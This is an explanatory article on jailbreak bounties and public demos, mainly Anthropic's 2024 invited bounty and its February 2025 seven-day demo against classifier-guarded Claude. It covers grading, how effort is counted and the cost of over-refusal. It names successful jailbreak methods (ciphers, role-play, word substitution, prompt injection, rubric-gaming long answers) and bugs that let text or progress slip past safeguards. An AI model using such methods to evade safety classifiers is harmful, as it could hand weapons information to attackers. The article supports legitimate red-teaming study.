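# Public bug bounties and time-limited demos for jailbreaking language models

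## What a jailbreak bounty is and what it counts

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. A jailbreak may put a forbidden question inside a story or role-play, encode it, or split it into parts that each look harmless. In a jailbreak bounty, the company that runs the model pays outsiders to find and report such prompts, usually under set rules and up to a maximum reward. These outsiders are red teamers, people who attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses.

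An attacker on a well-defended model has to get past several layers. The first is safety training, in which the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It is weak on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a large set of machine-assembled jailbreaks about chemical weapons. They had made the set harder by removing prompts that failed on a model without safety training. With safety training alone, Claude blocked 14 per cent of the jailbreaks. Adding safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts or answers and block those they judge harmful, raised this to about 95 per cent. Their output classifier scores an answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through. Classifiers also cause over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, so a company can usually get more protection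 if it accepts more over-refusal.

The last layer is account monitoring. A company can watch for signs of an attack and suspend or ban the user. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of ways to get around its suspensions and bans. A jailbreak bounty is a poor test of whether bans deter attackers, because red teamers with permission don't risk being banned. It can still test detection, and the rules of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* list that among the programme's aims.

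Companies also test all these layers with their own staff, but defenders mostly prepare for attacks they already know. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers partly on attacks that a model had generated from descriptions of known techniques. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two classes of attack that could evade that kind of defence. When a laboratory tests in private, the people who built the model also decide what counts as passing. The organisers of a public red-teaming event in 2023 made this argument for independent testing in a report summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). A bounty does more to find unfamiliar attacks than to make testing independent, since the company that pays normally still writes the rules and grades the results.

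### The events of 2023

Jailbreak bounties grew out of public events with small prizes and often harmless targets. The success rates from these events are no guide to current models. In May and June 2023, more than 2,800 people entered HackAPrompt, an online contest described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023). Each of its ten challenges gave a model an ordinary task, such as translation, and asked the contestant to override the instructions and make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers chose these targets because software could check them and nobody had to produce anything harmful. Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis as input.

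In August of that year the hacking conference DEF CON hosted a larger and looser event, with support from the White House. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried 21 challenges on models from eight developers. Each had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*. The three best scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500. Many challenges had little to do with safeguards. Judges accepted 76 per cent of submissions that tried to make a model get its sums wrong, but only 20 per cent of those that tried to make it excuse human rights violations, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. An average acceptance rate over all 21 challenges would therefore mix ordinary model errors with broken safeguards. The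 2024 edition was closer to a bounty. Participants worked on a single open model, OLMo, and a panel paid cash for documented flaws, according to *To Err is AI* (2024).

### Four formats

Since then, companies and contest platforms have settled on roughly four arrangements, which differ in who may take part, how long they run, and what earns money.

In an **invited bounty**, the company picks the participants and runs the programme for a limited period. Anthropic received 800 applications for its first one, invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 per report. OpenAI runs private campaigns of this kind on particular harms, including biological risk.

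A **standing programme** has no closing date. Anthropic's current one takes applications on a rolling basis through HackerOne, a platform that manages bounties for companies. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a version of the company's most advanced model with its classifiers on. They can submit a report at any time, for up to $35,000. The two formats can overlap, as Anthropic sometimes runs targeted campaigns within the standing programme to test classifiers it has not yet launched.

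In a **public live demo**, the company opens a guarded model to everyone for a fixed number of days, with or without prize money. Anthropic did this for a week in February 2025. The company gives up control over who attacks but gets a much larger and more varied group of attackers.

An **open contest with a leaderboard** also lets anyone in, but it pays entrants by rank. HackAPrompt had $37,500 in prizes, including $5,000 in cash for the first team and $500 for the fifth, and allowed up to 500 submissions a day. Paying by rank changes what people work on. HackAPrompt's scoring favoured short prompts, and prompts got shorter towards the deadline, which Schulhoff and colleagues attribute to contestants improving their scores. A company testing its defence gains little from slightly shorter versions of a known attack, and a bounty that pays for crossing a threshold gives nobody a reason to write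 them.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

All four formats borrow from the software bounty, under which a company pays for reports of security flaws in its code. OpenAI raised its rewards for these reports in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI applies a multiplier to high-quality reports, reasoning that a reliable proof of concept isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it, and demonstrates the damage. The engineer runs the proof, finds and changes the faulty code, and runs the proof again to confirm that the attack no longer works. OpenAI had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands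 Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

That programme has never covered jailbreaks. When it opened in April 2023, its rules excluded model safety problems because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI added a separate bounty for safety problems in March 2026, but it also excludes jailbreaks, which is why the private campaigns exist.

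One difficulty is that an attack can be hard to reproduce, because a model's answer can vary from one run to the next. For attacks that hijack AI agents, OpenAI's safety bounty requires only that the attack work at least half the time. Models also change over time. When Schulhoff and colleagues replayed successful ChatGPT prompts on a newer version, the prompts did poorly. They attributed this to constant updates and thought OpenAI was probably working to counter such attacks in its later models.

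Jailbreaks are harder to repair because there is no faulty line of code to fix, and blocking one wording may leave many others open. Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack, one that scattered a request through harmless text and one that disguised the answer. Anthropic responded by replacing its separate input and output classifiers with one that judges each answer together with its prompt, and it took new rounds of red teaming to find out whether the redesign helped. A company that buys jailbreaks is therefore paying as much for a measurement of how hard its system is to break as for examples to learn from.

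### Why companies pay for universal jailbreaks

Most jailbreak bounties pay in full only for a universal jailbreak, which is one prompting strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a domain. A narrow jailbreak depends on the particulars of one question or context.

Sharma and colleagues are concerned with non-experts who might use a model to do chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons work that they could not otherwise do. Uplift is the help a model gives beyond what the attacker could already do or find. They set three conditions for serious uplift. The answers must be reliable, because a novice cannot tell a correct procedure from a plausible wrong one. The model must help with the vast majority of the separate questions that come up along the way. The answers must also be specific and detailed, well beyond general knowledge. A universal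 jailbreak meets all three conditions and in effect gives the attacker a model with no safeguards.

Coverage matters because an attacker may need answers to every step of a process. Suppose a process has ten steps, each needing a detailed answer, and a jailbreak gets each answer 60 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model with the same 60 per cent figure, and call it illustrative. It probably overstates the defence's strength, since a real attacker can try again, switch to another jailbreak for the questions that fail, or look up the missing step elsewhere.

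The argument also depends heavily on the attacker being a novice. A narrow jailbreak may be enough for a trained chemist who is stuck on a single step, because the chemist needs only one answer and can check it. Bounties do give some credit for partial success. Anthropic, for example, pays on a sliding scale according to how detailed and accurate the answers are. But the headline result is nearly always whether anyone found a universal jailbreak, which is far more relevant to the novice than to the chemist.

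The meaning of "universal jailbreak" depends on a programme's questions and grading, so two companies, or one company in two different years, can both announce that nobody found one and mean rather different things. Each programme has a fixed list of target questions that a participant must get the guarded model to answer. Anthropic's first bounty had ten, and a universal jailbreak had to get the model to answer all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, as measured by rubric grading, which scores an answer against a prepared list of key details. The 2026 work had eight, and Cunningham and colleagues also counted a lesser category, the high-risk vulnerability, for any attack that got the model to answer more than five at that level of detail.

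### Participants, hours, attempts, submissions, reports

A result also includes the effort behind it, which organisers count in at least five ways: participants, hours, attempts, submissions and reports. The number of participants depends on who is included. Anthropic invited 405 people to its first bounty and estimated that 183 were active, meaning that they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Hours measure the time participants spend working. An attempt is one try against the model, and a submission is a try that the participant sends in for judging. A report contains the evidence for one jailbreak, normally the model's answers to every target question.

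In a hypothetical contest with ten target questions, 200 people enter, spend a total of 2,000 hours and make 40,000 attempts. They send in 30 reports, each with one answer to each question, which makes 300 submissions. The judges accept 120 of those answers, from 24 people. They accept all ten answers in only one report.

| Unit | What one divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 120 accepted answers by 40,000 attempts | 0.3% |
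| Submission | 120 accepted answers by 300 submissions | 40% |
| Participant | 24 people with an accepted answer by 200 people | 12% |
| Report | 1 complete report by 30 reports | 3.3% |
| Hour | 120 accepted answers by 2,000 hours | one every 17 hours or so |

The company could correctly announce that attackers found a single universal jailbreak in 2,000 hours, and a critic could correctly reply that four in ten submissions succeeded.

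In the HackAPrompt contest, 83.2 per cent of submitted prompts succeeded, against 7.7 per cent of those tried in the practice area on the same models. People experimented in the practice area and mostly submitted prompts they had already seen work, so the higher figure reflects contestants' judgement of their own prompts at least as much as the models' weakness.

The DEF CON organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. The accepted submissions amount to 42 per cent of all submissions (the slides print 45.39) but only 15 per cent of conversations. ITPro Today then mistakenly gave 2,702, the number accepted, as the total number of submissions.

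Hours are the hardest unit of effort to count, though they seem the most natural. For its first bounty, Anthropic estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, which it checked against participants' survey answers. The 90 per cent interval ran from 3,242 to 7,417, and the researchers warn that relying on self-reports may have inflated the estimate. Attempts are easier to count because the server logs them. Cunningham and colleagues mainly report discoveries per thousand queries, since their systems had received unequal amounts of red teaming. But a query that someone spent an afternoon composing counts the same as one of a thousand variants from a script, so a contest with many scripted queries can make a model look harder to break than it is.

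## Anthropic's first invited bounty

Anthropic announced the bounty on 8 August 2024 and took applications until 16 August. The company already had an invitation-only programme on HackerOne that paid for safety problems in its released models. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered participants early access to a defence the company had not yet deployed, and up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. That seems to overlook Anthropic's earlier programme, but there was little precedent for such bounties.

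Anthropic said it would contact successful applicants in the autumn. Sharma and colleagues reported the results in January 2025 without saying when the bounty began or ended, and Anthropic's summary of their paper mentions only a two-month period. The bounty most likely ran in the last months of 2024.

### Recruitment

Anthropic invited 405 people, all but six of whom had answered the public announcement. The application form asked about their experience with jailbreaks and included open-ended questions. Anthropic used its model Claude 3 Opus to score the answers from one to five for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest-scoring people, about half of the 800 applicants. Most had some red-teaming experience. They included newcomers, university professors, red-teaming contractors and self-described full-time bounty hunters.

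Screening for ethics makes sense before paying people to extract weapons information, but it also excludes some of the people most like a real attacker. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants represented only a subset of possible adversaries. But the participants also had an advantage, because Anthropic described the architecture of the defence to them.

Fewer than half of those invited, 183 people, were counted as active. The two thresholds given earlier, 15 queries and three blocks by the classifiers, are very low for this system, which refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. A participant who used the access for everyday work could expect six or seven blocks in 15 queries and would count as active. The number who seriously attacked the model may well be smaller than 183. Cunningham and colleagues later dealt with a similar problem in Anthropic's newer bounties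 by counting queries only from users who had more than 5 per cent of their queries blocked, because others might have been using the programme for something else.

### The task and the pay

Participants attacked the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had built both the input and output classifiers from the same Claude model. All ten target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the announcement had also mentioned cybersecurity.

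Anthropic paid more for reports that answered more of the target questions. It paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work, including almost $3,000 for surveys about working time.

### How the grading worked

To grade answers to each target question, Anthropic needed to know what an attacker would get without safeguards, so it used a helpful-only model. Such a model is trained to be useful but doesn't get the usual safety training.

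1. The helpful-only model answers the question five times.
2. A language model lists the key details in each answer and groups them by topic. One answer typically yields between 8 and 18 topics. Anthropic's instructions were to leave out general knowledge, most safety precautions and any words from the question itself, so that nobody could score by repeating the question.
3. A language model merges the five lists into one rubric and keeps the topics that recur in most of them. Each topic is worth one point, however many of its details an answer contains.
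4. Anthropic calculates how many points the helpful-only answers score on average. Most cover about two-thirds of the rubric.
5. Half of that average, rounded up, becomes the pass mark.
6. If a participant's answer is in code or another language, a model first turns it into plain English. A grading model then marks each topic as present or absent and adds up the points.

The rubric for one question had 12 topics, and helpful-only answers scored 9.2 on average. The pass mark was half of that, rounded up to five. An answer could therefore have "half the detail of an unguarded model" while covering only 42 per cent of the rubric.

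HackerOne's staff ran the grader on each report and told the participant which answers had passed, but not their scores. For most of the programme, the participant could then revise the report and resubmit it once. Sharma and colleagues point out that this was more help than a real attacker would get. Participants also had to supply the ID number of each message. When a report seemed to pass at least two questions, Anthropic used these numbers to retrieve the original exchange and grade it again. This prevented participants from passing off answers they had written themselves as the model's.

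This kind of grading takes little effort and is consistent, but it measures how closely an answer resembles one model's answers, not whether it is correct. If the helpful-only model makes the same mistake in most of its five answers, the mistake can become a scoring point. A sound answer that uses a different method could fail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics had trouble separating harmless knowledge from information that would help an attacker, and that this could cause errors in both directions.

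### Estimating hours from logs

Anthropic had a log of every query, but a log does not show how long somebody spent thinking between queries. Sharma and colleagues divided time into buckets of equal length and treated a participant as working throughout any bucket in which they sent at least one query. The estimate for each person is then:

hours worked = length of a bucket × number of buckets with at least one query

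The result depends heavily on bucket length. Suppose a participant sends queries at 10:02, 10:14 and 10:50. With ten-minute buckets, the queries fall in three buckets, which count as half an hour of work. With half-hour buckets, they fall in two, which count as a full hour.

To choose the bucket length, the researchers surveyed participants during the programme and received 69 reports of hours worked. Each respondent got $50, and Anthropic told them explicitly that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. The researchers picked the length that brought the total from the logs closest to the respondents' reported total, then applied it to everyone. This gave 4,720 hours, or about 26 for each active participant.

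The researchers based the 90 per cent interval, from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, on a bootstrap, a method that redraws the survey answers at random many times (here 100,000) and records how much the estimate varies. To test how reliable such intervals were, they split the 69 answers into groups of 45 and 24 a thousand times, each time fitting the bucket length to the larger group and predicting the total hours of the smaller one. The interval had to run from about the 0.05th to the 99.95th percentile of the bootstrap results to contain the reported total nine times in ten. The usual range for a 90 per cent interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, would have been much too narrow.

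Automated attacks could in principle have distorted the count, since a script can add hours while nobody is working. The researchers repeated the calculation without the queries that came too fast for a person to send by hand, and the mean changed by less than 150 hours.

The paper's abstract gives the total as "over 3,000 estimated hours", which matches the bottom of the interval. That is sensible given the uncertainty, but the interval does not account for participants overstating their hours. If they claimed one and a half times the hours they worked, the mean would fall to about 3,150 and the bottom of the interval to about 2,160. Hours are also not quite comparable across Anthropic's studies, because Cunningham and colleagues later used five-minute buckets.

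### Results

Participants sent in 113 reports, and by Anthropic's count none passed all ten target questions. Reviewers set 28 aside because HackerOne had marked 17 as not applicable, nine attacked the wrong subject, and a resubmission had replaced two. That left 85 for closer analysis.

Nine reports passed more than six questions, so the best attacks came fairly close. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard that required about as much detail as a helpful-only answer. No report passed more than five questions at that level. When they pooled each participant's reports, the most successful person passed six, which is the source of the 60 per cent in their model of a multi-step process.

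The results under the stricter standard are weaker evidence than they look, because a participant earned the full payment for a question with an answer that had half the detail, and had no reason to try for more. Sharma and colleagues say that participants might have found more powerful attacks with sufficient incentives. Anthropic later added a small bonus for answers with at least 75 per cent of the detail.

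The target questions also varied widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports passed the easiest but only four passed the hardest, so at most four could have passed all ten. With a slightly easier list, somebody might have found a universal jailbreak against the same defence. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered. That is the right principle, although it makes the headline result depend on the company's view of what such a person needs.

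### Exploiting the rubric

Participants tried the familiar role-play, encodings and split requests, along with gradual escalation over several turns and text inside images. Some used other language models to help. In the highest-scoring reports, participants mainly used two simpler methods. They replaced the dangerous terms in a question with innocent or vaguer ones, or they asked for very long answers, which could earn rubric points through length alone.

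Sharma and colleagues print two passing answers to the question with 12 topics, which was about a toxin. For one, the participant combined the outputs of four prompts. Two of the outputs scored nothing, and the other two, which described general laboratory methods, brought the total to exactly five points. The other answer came from a single prompt that named neither the toxin nor its source. It scored eight points, close to the helpful-only average of 9.2. The grader gave both answers credit for steps and equipment that were on the rubric but are common to many ordinary procedures.

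Some of Anthropic's choices made this easier. The instructions for the grading model said to count a key detail even if it seemed to be hidden in irrelevant text. That prevents an attacker from concealing a real answer, but it also helps someone who has padded an empty one. The bounty also left out a step from Anthropic's automated tests, in which another model read each answer alongside the original question and decided whether the question had actually been answered. The researchers found that making this a separate step reduced the number of harmless answers graded as harmful.

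The researchers concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading instead of the defence. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. The researchers also reran a random tenth of the bounty queries on several versions of the model.

| Version of the model | Share of queries that got a passing answer |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only | about 16% |
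| With safety training | about 14% |
| With safety training and the input classifier | 2% |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even without safeguards, the model gave a passing answer to only about one query in six. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the defence. Some queries were presumably also early experiments. Of the attacks that worked without safeguards, safety training stopped very few and the classifiers stopped nearly all.

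Some of the disguised answers may still have been useful to a trained person, who would know what the harmless substitute stood for. The people who reviewed these answers by hand and found them unhelpful had also built the defence.

The weak grading raised scores, so it cannot explain why nobody passed all ten questions. The nine best reports were therefore probably further from a universal jailbreak than their scores suggest. The weak grading also means that participants spent part of the 4,720 hours beating the rubric rather than testing the classifiers.

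### A success that came from a bug

One report at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak. The output classifier was supposed to stop an answer as soon as it flagged harmful content, but a deployment error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly a hundred English words), enough to contain several of the details on a rubric. Sharma and colleagues did not count the report as a success because the classifier had correctly flagged the content.

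This is fair if the aim is to measure the classifier. But an attacker does not care why the text arrived, and the system that participants faced was vulnerable. Anthropic has since moved towards the attacker's view. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) recognises jailbreaks that result from infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities. Under that rule, the first bounty would probably have ended with one universal jailbreak instead of none. Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

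### The cost in refusals

The classifiers in the bounty refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues call this rate impractically high; they had put robustness first when they designed the classifiers and set their thresholds. The system was also expensive to run.

The filter was harder to jailbreak because it refused a great many harmless questions, so a participant who made a dangerous question look harmless could still be refused. The bounty is good evidence that a defence of this kind can hold up against skilled people for two months if its owner accepts enormous over-refusal. It is much weaker evidence about a defence with a refusal rate that customers would tolerate.

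The researchers then built improved classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Fewer attacks from the sample of bounty queries succeeded against this version than against the original, and it refused only about 1.74 per cent of Claude.ai traffic. Another version, covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. These are large improvements, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the comparison may not be fully representative, because the attacks came from people trying to beat the older system and nobody had yet looked for weak points in the new one.

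For its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic collected attacks from the bounty that had produced at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer. The older classifiers blocked 93.1 per cent of them, and the classifiers it was preparing to release blocked 98.3 per cent.

The company also used about 16,000 of the prompts to test how quickly it could respond to new jailbreaks. It split them by date, had language models write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the results. On the later half, the success rate of attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Making the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though Anthropic notes that putting one into service can take days. Over-refusal rose again, from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent on a set of difficult biology questions. The later attacks were probably less novel than a stranger's would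 be, since many of the same people presumably contributed to both halves and reused their methods.

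## Anthropic's public seven-day demo of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic hosted a public demo of a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited anyone to try to jailbreak it. Anthropic announced the demo in the post that summarised the first bounty, and said it wanted to test the defence under real-world conditions, beyond the testing in the paper. The defence was much more permissive than the one used in the bounty, and the demo exposed it to far more people.

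### A defence with far fewer refusals

Anthropic trains its classifiers on example prompts and answers that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For the version that followed the prototype, Sharma and colleagues limited the constitution to chemical weapons and greatly expanded its list of permitted content, which includes topics such as high-school chemistry and household products.

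They also changed how they set the thresholds, the scores above which a classifier blocks text. They first fixed limits on over-refusal, then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit was an increase of half a percentage point in refusals on a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations.

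Compared with the same model without classifiers, this system raised refusals on Claude.ai by only 0.38 percentage points and took 23.7 per cent more compute to run. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on questions about chemistry, so students and working chemists probably lose more harmless answers than other users do.

Anthropic did not publish a refusal rate for the demo. But the demo most likely used these improved classifiers or very similar ones, since it covered the same subject and opened within days of the paper.

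In earlier automated tests, Sharma and colleagues disguised ten target questions with a large library of attack techniques, and no single disguise got answers to all ten. They took this as a sign that the classifiers would also resist universal jailbreaks. This was fairly weak evidence, because a script applies each disguise as written, whereas a person can study why an attack failed and adjust it.

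### Eight levels and an instant verdict

The demo presented its eight target questions as successive levels. VentureBeat reported on launch day that the aim was to beat all eight with one jailbreak, but the software let participants advance with any attack that worked.

A copy of Claude served as an automatic grader and decided who advanced. It was instructed to compare the answer a participant obtained with one from an internal model without safeguards and judge whether the two shared enough details. This method was simpler than the bounty's rubrics and much faster. Participants got a verdict immediately and could keep trying.

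| | First bounty, 2024 | Public demo, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | 405 invited people | Anyone |
| Length | About two months | Seven days |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Target questions | Ten | Eight, in sequence |
| Feedback | Usually one resubmission | Immediate verdicts, repeated tries |
| Top reward | Up to $15,000 for any qualifying report | $20,000, for the first universal jailbreak only |
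| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The demo differed in too many ways to tell which change made a universal jailbreak easier to find. The more permissive classifiers, the instant grader and the shorter list of questions are all obvious candidates.

Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it would expect to patch weaknesses as they appeared. This helped attackers, because whatever they learned remained useful through the seventh day. It also made the result easier to interpret, because all the hours were spent attacking the same system.

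### The interface bug

VentureBeat reported on launch day that nobody had yet broken the model by Anthropic's definition, but that a bug in the interface had let some people advance through the levels without a jailbreak. One of them was Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker who specialises in universal jailbreaks.

Pliny gave a fuller account in a podcast interview ten months later, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). Pliny had passed about four levels with a modified version of an old jailbreak when the page stopped showing new questions. Pliny resubmitted the previous answer, the page accepted it, and further clicks led to the closing message. Pliny posted a video of this. Anthropic replied that it had fixed the bug and that its servers had recorded no winner so far, and it invited people to keep trying. Pliny's progress had gone back to the beginning.

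Unlike the bug in the first bounty, which let harmful text through, this one moved people forward without giving them anything new from the model, so their progress should not count as a success. But the reset discouraged a very experienced attacker on the first day. In its account of the results, Anthropic does not mention the bug or say whether the published counts exclude people who advanced that way. The server check that Pliny describes suggests that the company could identify them.

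If Pliny's recollection is right, an adapted version of a well-known universal jailbreak passed the first four of the demo's eight levels on the day it opened. None of the successful attacks in the bounty had used such a jailbreak, which makes these levels more interesting than the last four. But Pliny complained that the grader often passed bad answers and failed good ones, so it's hard to know how meaningful those four passes were.

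### Prizes from the third day

At launch the demo offered no money, and some people objected. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* quotes a Twitter user's complaint that Anthropic was having the community "do your work for you with no reward". On 5 February the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels by any means and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

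Pliny had expected a bounty and declined to compete for it unless Anthropic released the data from the demo. In the interview, Pliny argued that the company was relying on outsiders because it didn't have enough researchers to explore every kind of attack, and that those outsiders deserved to see what their work had produced, even if after a delay. Anthropic did not release the data.

An unedited release would have included working attacks and detailed answers about chemical weapons, which no responsible company could publish. But that is a weak argument against releasing a selection of failed attempts, or of successful ones with the answers removed, once newer classifiers could block them.

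### The first people through

For five days nobody passed all eight levels. On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed them all, after about 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of collective effort (The Decoder, 2025). Leike added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the time the demo closed the next day, three more entrants had passed or were about to be confirmed, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

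Anthropic later emphasised the five days of resistance. The company offered no prize for about the first two days, and the first complete pass came roughly four days after it began offering money. A week is also a short time to search for jailbreaks. If the demo had closed after five days, Anthropic could have reported no complete passes.

### Who the 339 were

In its results of 13 February, Anthropic said that 339 jailbreakers had tried to break the system, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. According to a footnote, the 339 were only the people who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 people tried the demo, in more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. The company's chart of passes therefore starts with 339 people at level one, the same as its reported number of participants.

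| Stage | Entrants | Share of everyone who tried |
|---|---|---|
| Tried the demo | 13,960 | 100% |
| Passed level one | 339 | 2.4% |
| Passed level seven | 6 | 0.04% |
| Passed level eight | 4 | 0.03% |

The figure for level seven comes from Anthropic's remark that two users passed the seventh question but not the eighth. The table is weak evidence of which question was hardest, because people met the questions in order and anyone stuck on an early level never reached the later ones. The first bounty is better evidence because participants had the whole list.

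Anthropic used the filter because it wanted to know how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience. Some filter was necessary, since the roughly 13,600 people outside the 339 averaged less than half an hour and about 37 chats each, and many were presumably just curious. The 339 averaged about 11 hours and nearly 900 chats each.

Counting only the 339 participants who passed a level selects for success rather than experience. It would exclude a skilled person who worked on the first question for 20 hours and failed, but include a beginner who got lucky in ten minutes. The filter leaves out some of the defence's best results, which makes the success rate per participant look higher (1.2 per cent instead of 0.03) and the total effort look smaller. Participants probably spent between 3,700 and 10,000 hours on serious attempts, and Anthropic has published nothing that narrows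 this range.

The figure of 339 also can't be compared with the first bounty's 183 active participants, because they did not need a successful answer to be counted. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* simply gives 339 as the number of participants, so a reader who saw only that would underestimate the crowd by a factor of about 40.

The final results give the same totals, including the hours, as Leike posted with about a day of the demo left. Either the last day added too little to change the rounded figures, or the final results reused the earlier ones. Anthropic gave an interval for the hours in the first bounty but not for those in the demo.

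### Four passes and one universal jailbreak

Four entrants passed all eight levels, and Anthropic then had to decide whose jailbreak was universal.

Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, won the $20,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak. Valen Tagliabue won the $10,000 prize for being the first to pass all eight levels. Andres Aldana also passed every level, but neither Aldana's attacks nor Tagliabue's met the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne, each used several individual jailbreaks.

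Anthropic classed the remaining entry, by Hunter Senft-Grupp, as borderline. Senft-Grupp had to change the jailbreak substantially for some of the questions and, for the last one, put parts of the answer into the prompt. Supplying parts of the answer weakens the entry more, because the attacker must already know them and a novice wouldn't. The attack may still have got the model to confirm or complete the rest, which would explain why Anthropic did not reject it outright.

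The announced terms did not require Anthropic to pay Aldana or Senft-Grupp, but it paid them a combined $25,000, which brought the total to $55,000.

How to classify the borderline case depends on what counts as one jailbreak. Each question needs a different prompt, and an attack may run over several messages, so no jailbreak uses identical text for all eight questions. Pliny raised this difficulty in the interview. HackerOne's definition, a single input that works consistently, is stricter than Anthropic's, which refers to a prompting strategy. Under Anthropic's definition, somebody has to judge how far an attacker can adapt a strategy before it becomes a new one, and Anthropic made that judgment in the demo.

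The show notes for Latent Space list "goalpost moving" among the complaints about the challenge, and one of the hosts said that asking for the same jailbreak at every level had felt a bit like that. The charge is mostly unfair, because Anthropic had set this requirement in the first bounty, and VentureBeat's report shows that it applied on the first day of the challenge. The levels may have caused the confusion, because people could advance with any attack and were congratulated at the end, which made finishing seem like the goal.

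### What worked

Anthropic lists four kinds of attack among the most successful: codes and ciphers that disguised the answer from the output classifier, role-play, innocent words in place of dangerous ones, and prompt injection, which inserts instructions that compete with the developer's. Participants often set up the role-play in the system prompt, the standing instructions normally written by an application's developer. Customers with programming access can write a system prompt, but people using an ordinary chat page usually cannot.

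Word substitution had also done well in the first bounty, but codes had not featured in its highest-scoring reports. Codes exploit a weakness of this design. The output classifier saw only the answer, so an answer that made sense only alongside the prompt could look harmless. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, but some evidently got past it. Cunningham and colleagues later redesigned the system to correct this weakness.

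Anthropic did not say which methods the winning team used. The automated tests had left open whether a single strategy could work on every question, because no disguise in them had worked on all ten. During the demo, people found such a strategy within a week, and it worked on all eight of the demo's questions.

### The grader's errors

Anthropic checked the grader's records after the demo and found that it had refused to grade about 1 per cent of all submissions and 10 per cent of those on the fourth question. The grader was a version of Claude, and its safety training presumably caused some of these refusals. Anthropic estimated that about 1 per cent of the refused submissions on question four would have passed if it had first decoded the answers more thoroughly and used a helpful-only model as the grader.

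Across all questions, 0.26 per cent of submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. Most people who encountered such an error ran the grader again. After Anthropic corrected the errors and regraded the submissions of the two users who had stopped at the eighth question, the number of complete passes was still four. Grader refusals are therefore unlikely to have prevented a fifth complete pass, though they may have delayed some people at level four.

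This is a much smaller problem than the one Pliny describes, but the two accounts are compatible. The 0.26 per cent measures how often a rerun would have changed the verdict, not how often the verdict was right. If a grader consistently passes long, vague answers, running it again will produce the same wrong result. The first bounty's grader had that fault, and Anthropic reported no check for it among the 339 people who passed level one of the demo, so some of those passes may have been for vague answers. Anthropic examined the four complete passes individually and describes their answers as detailed.

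### Whether partial jailbreaks should count

On the day the demo opened, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, discussed the results of the first bounty. He said he was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show concerning gaps in the protection.

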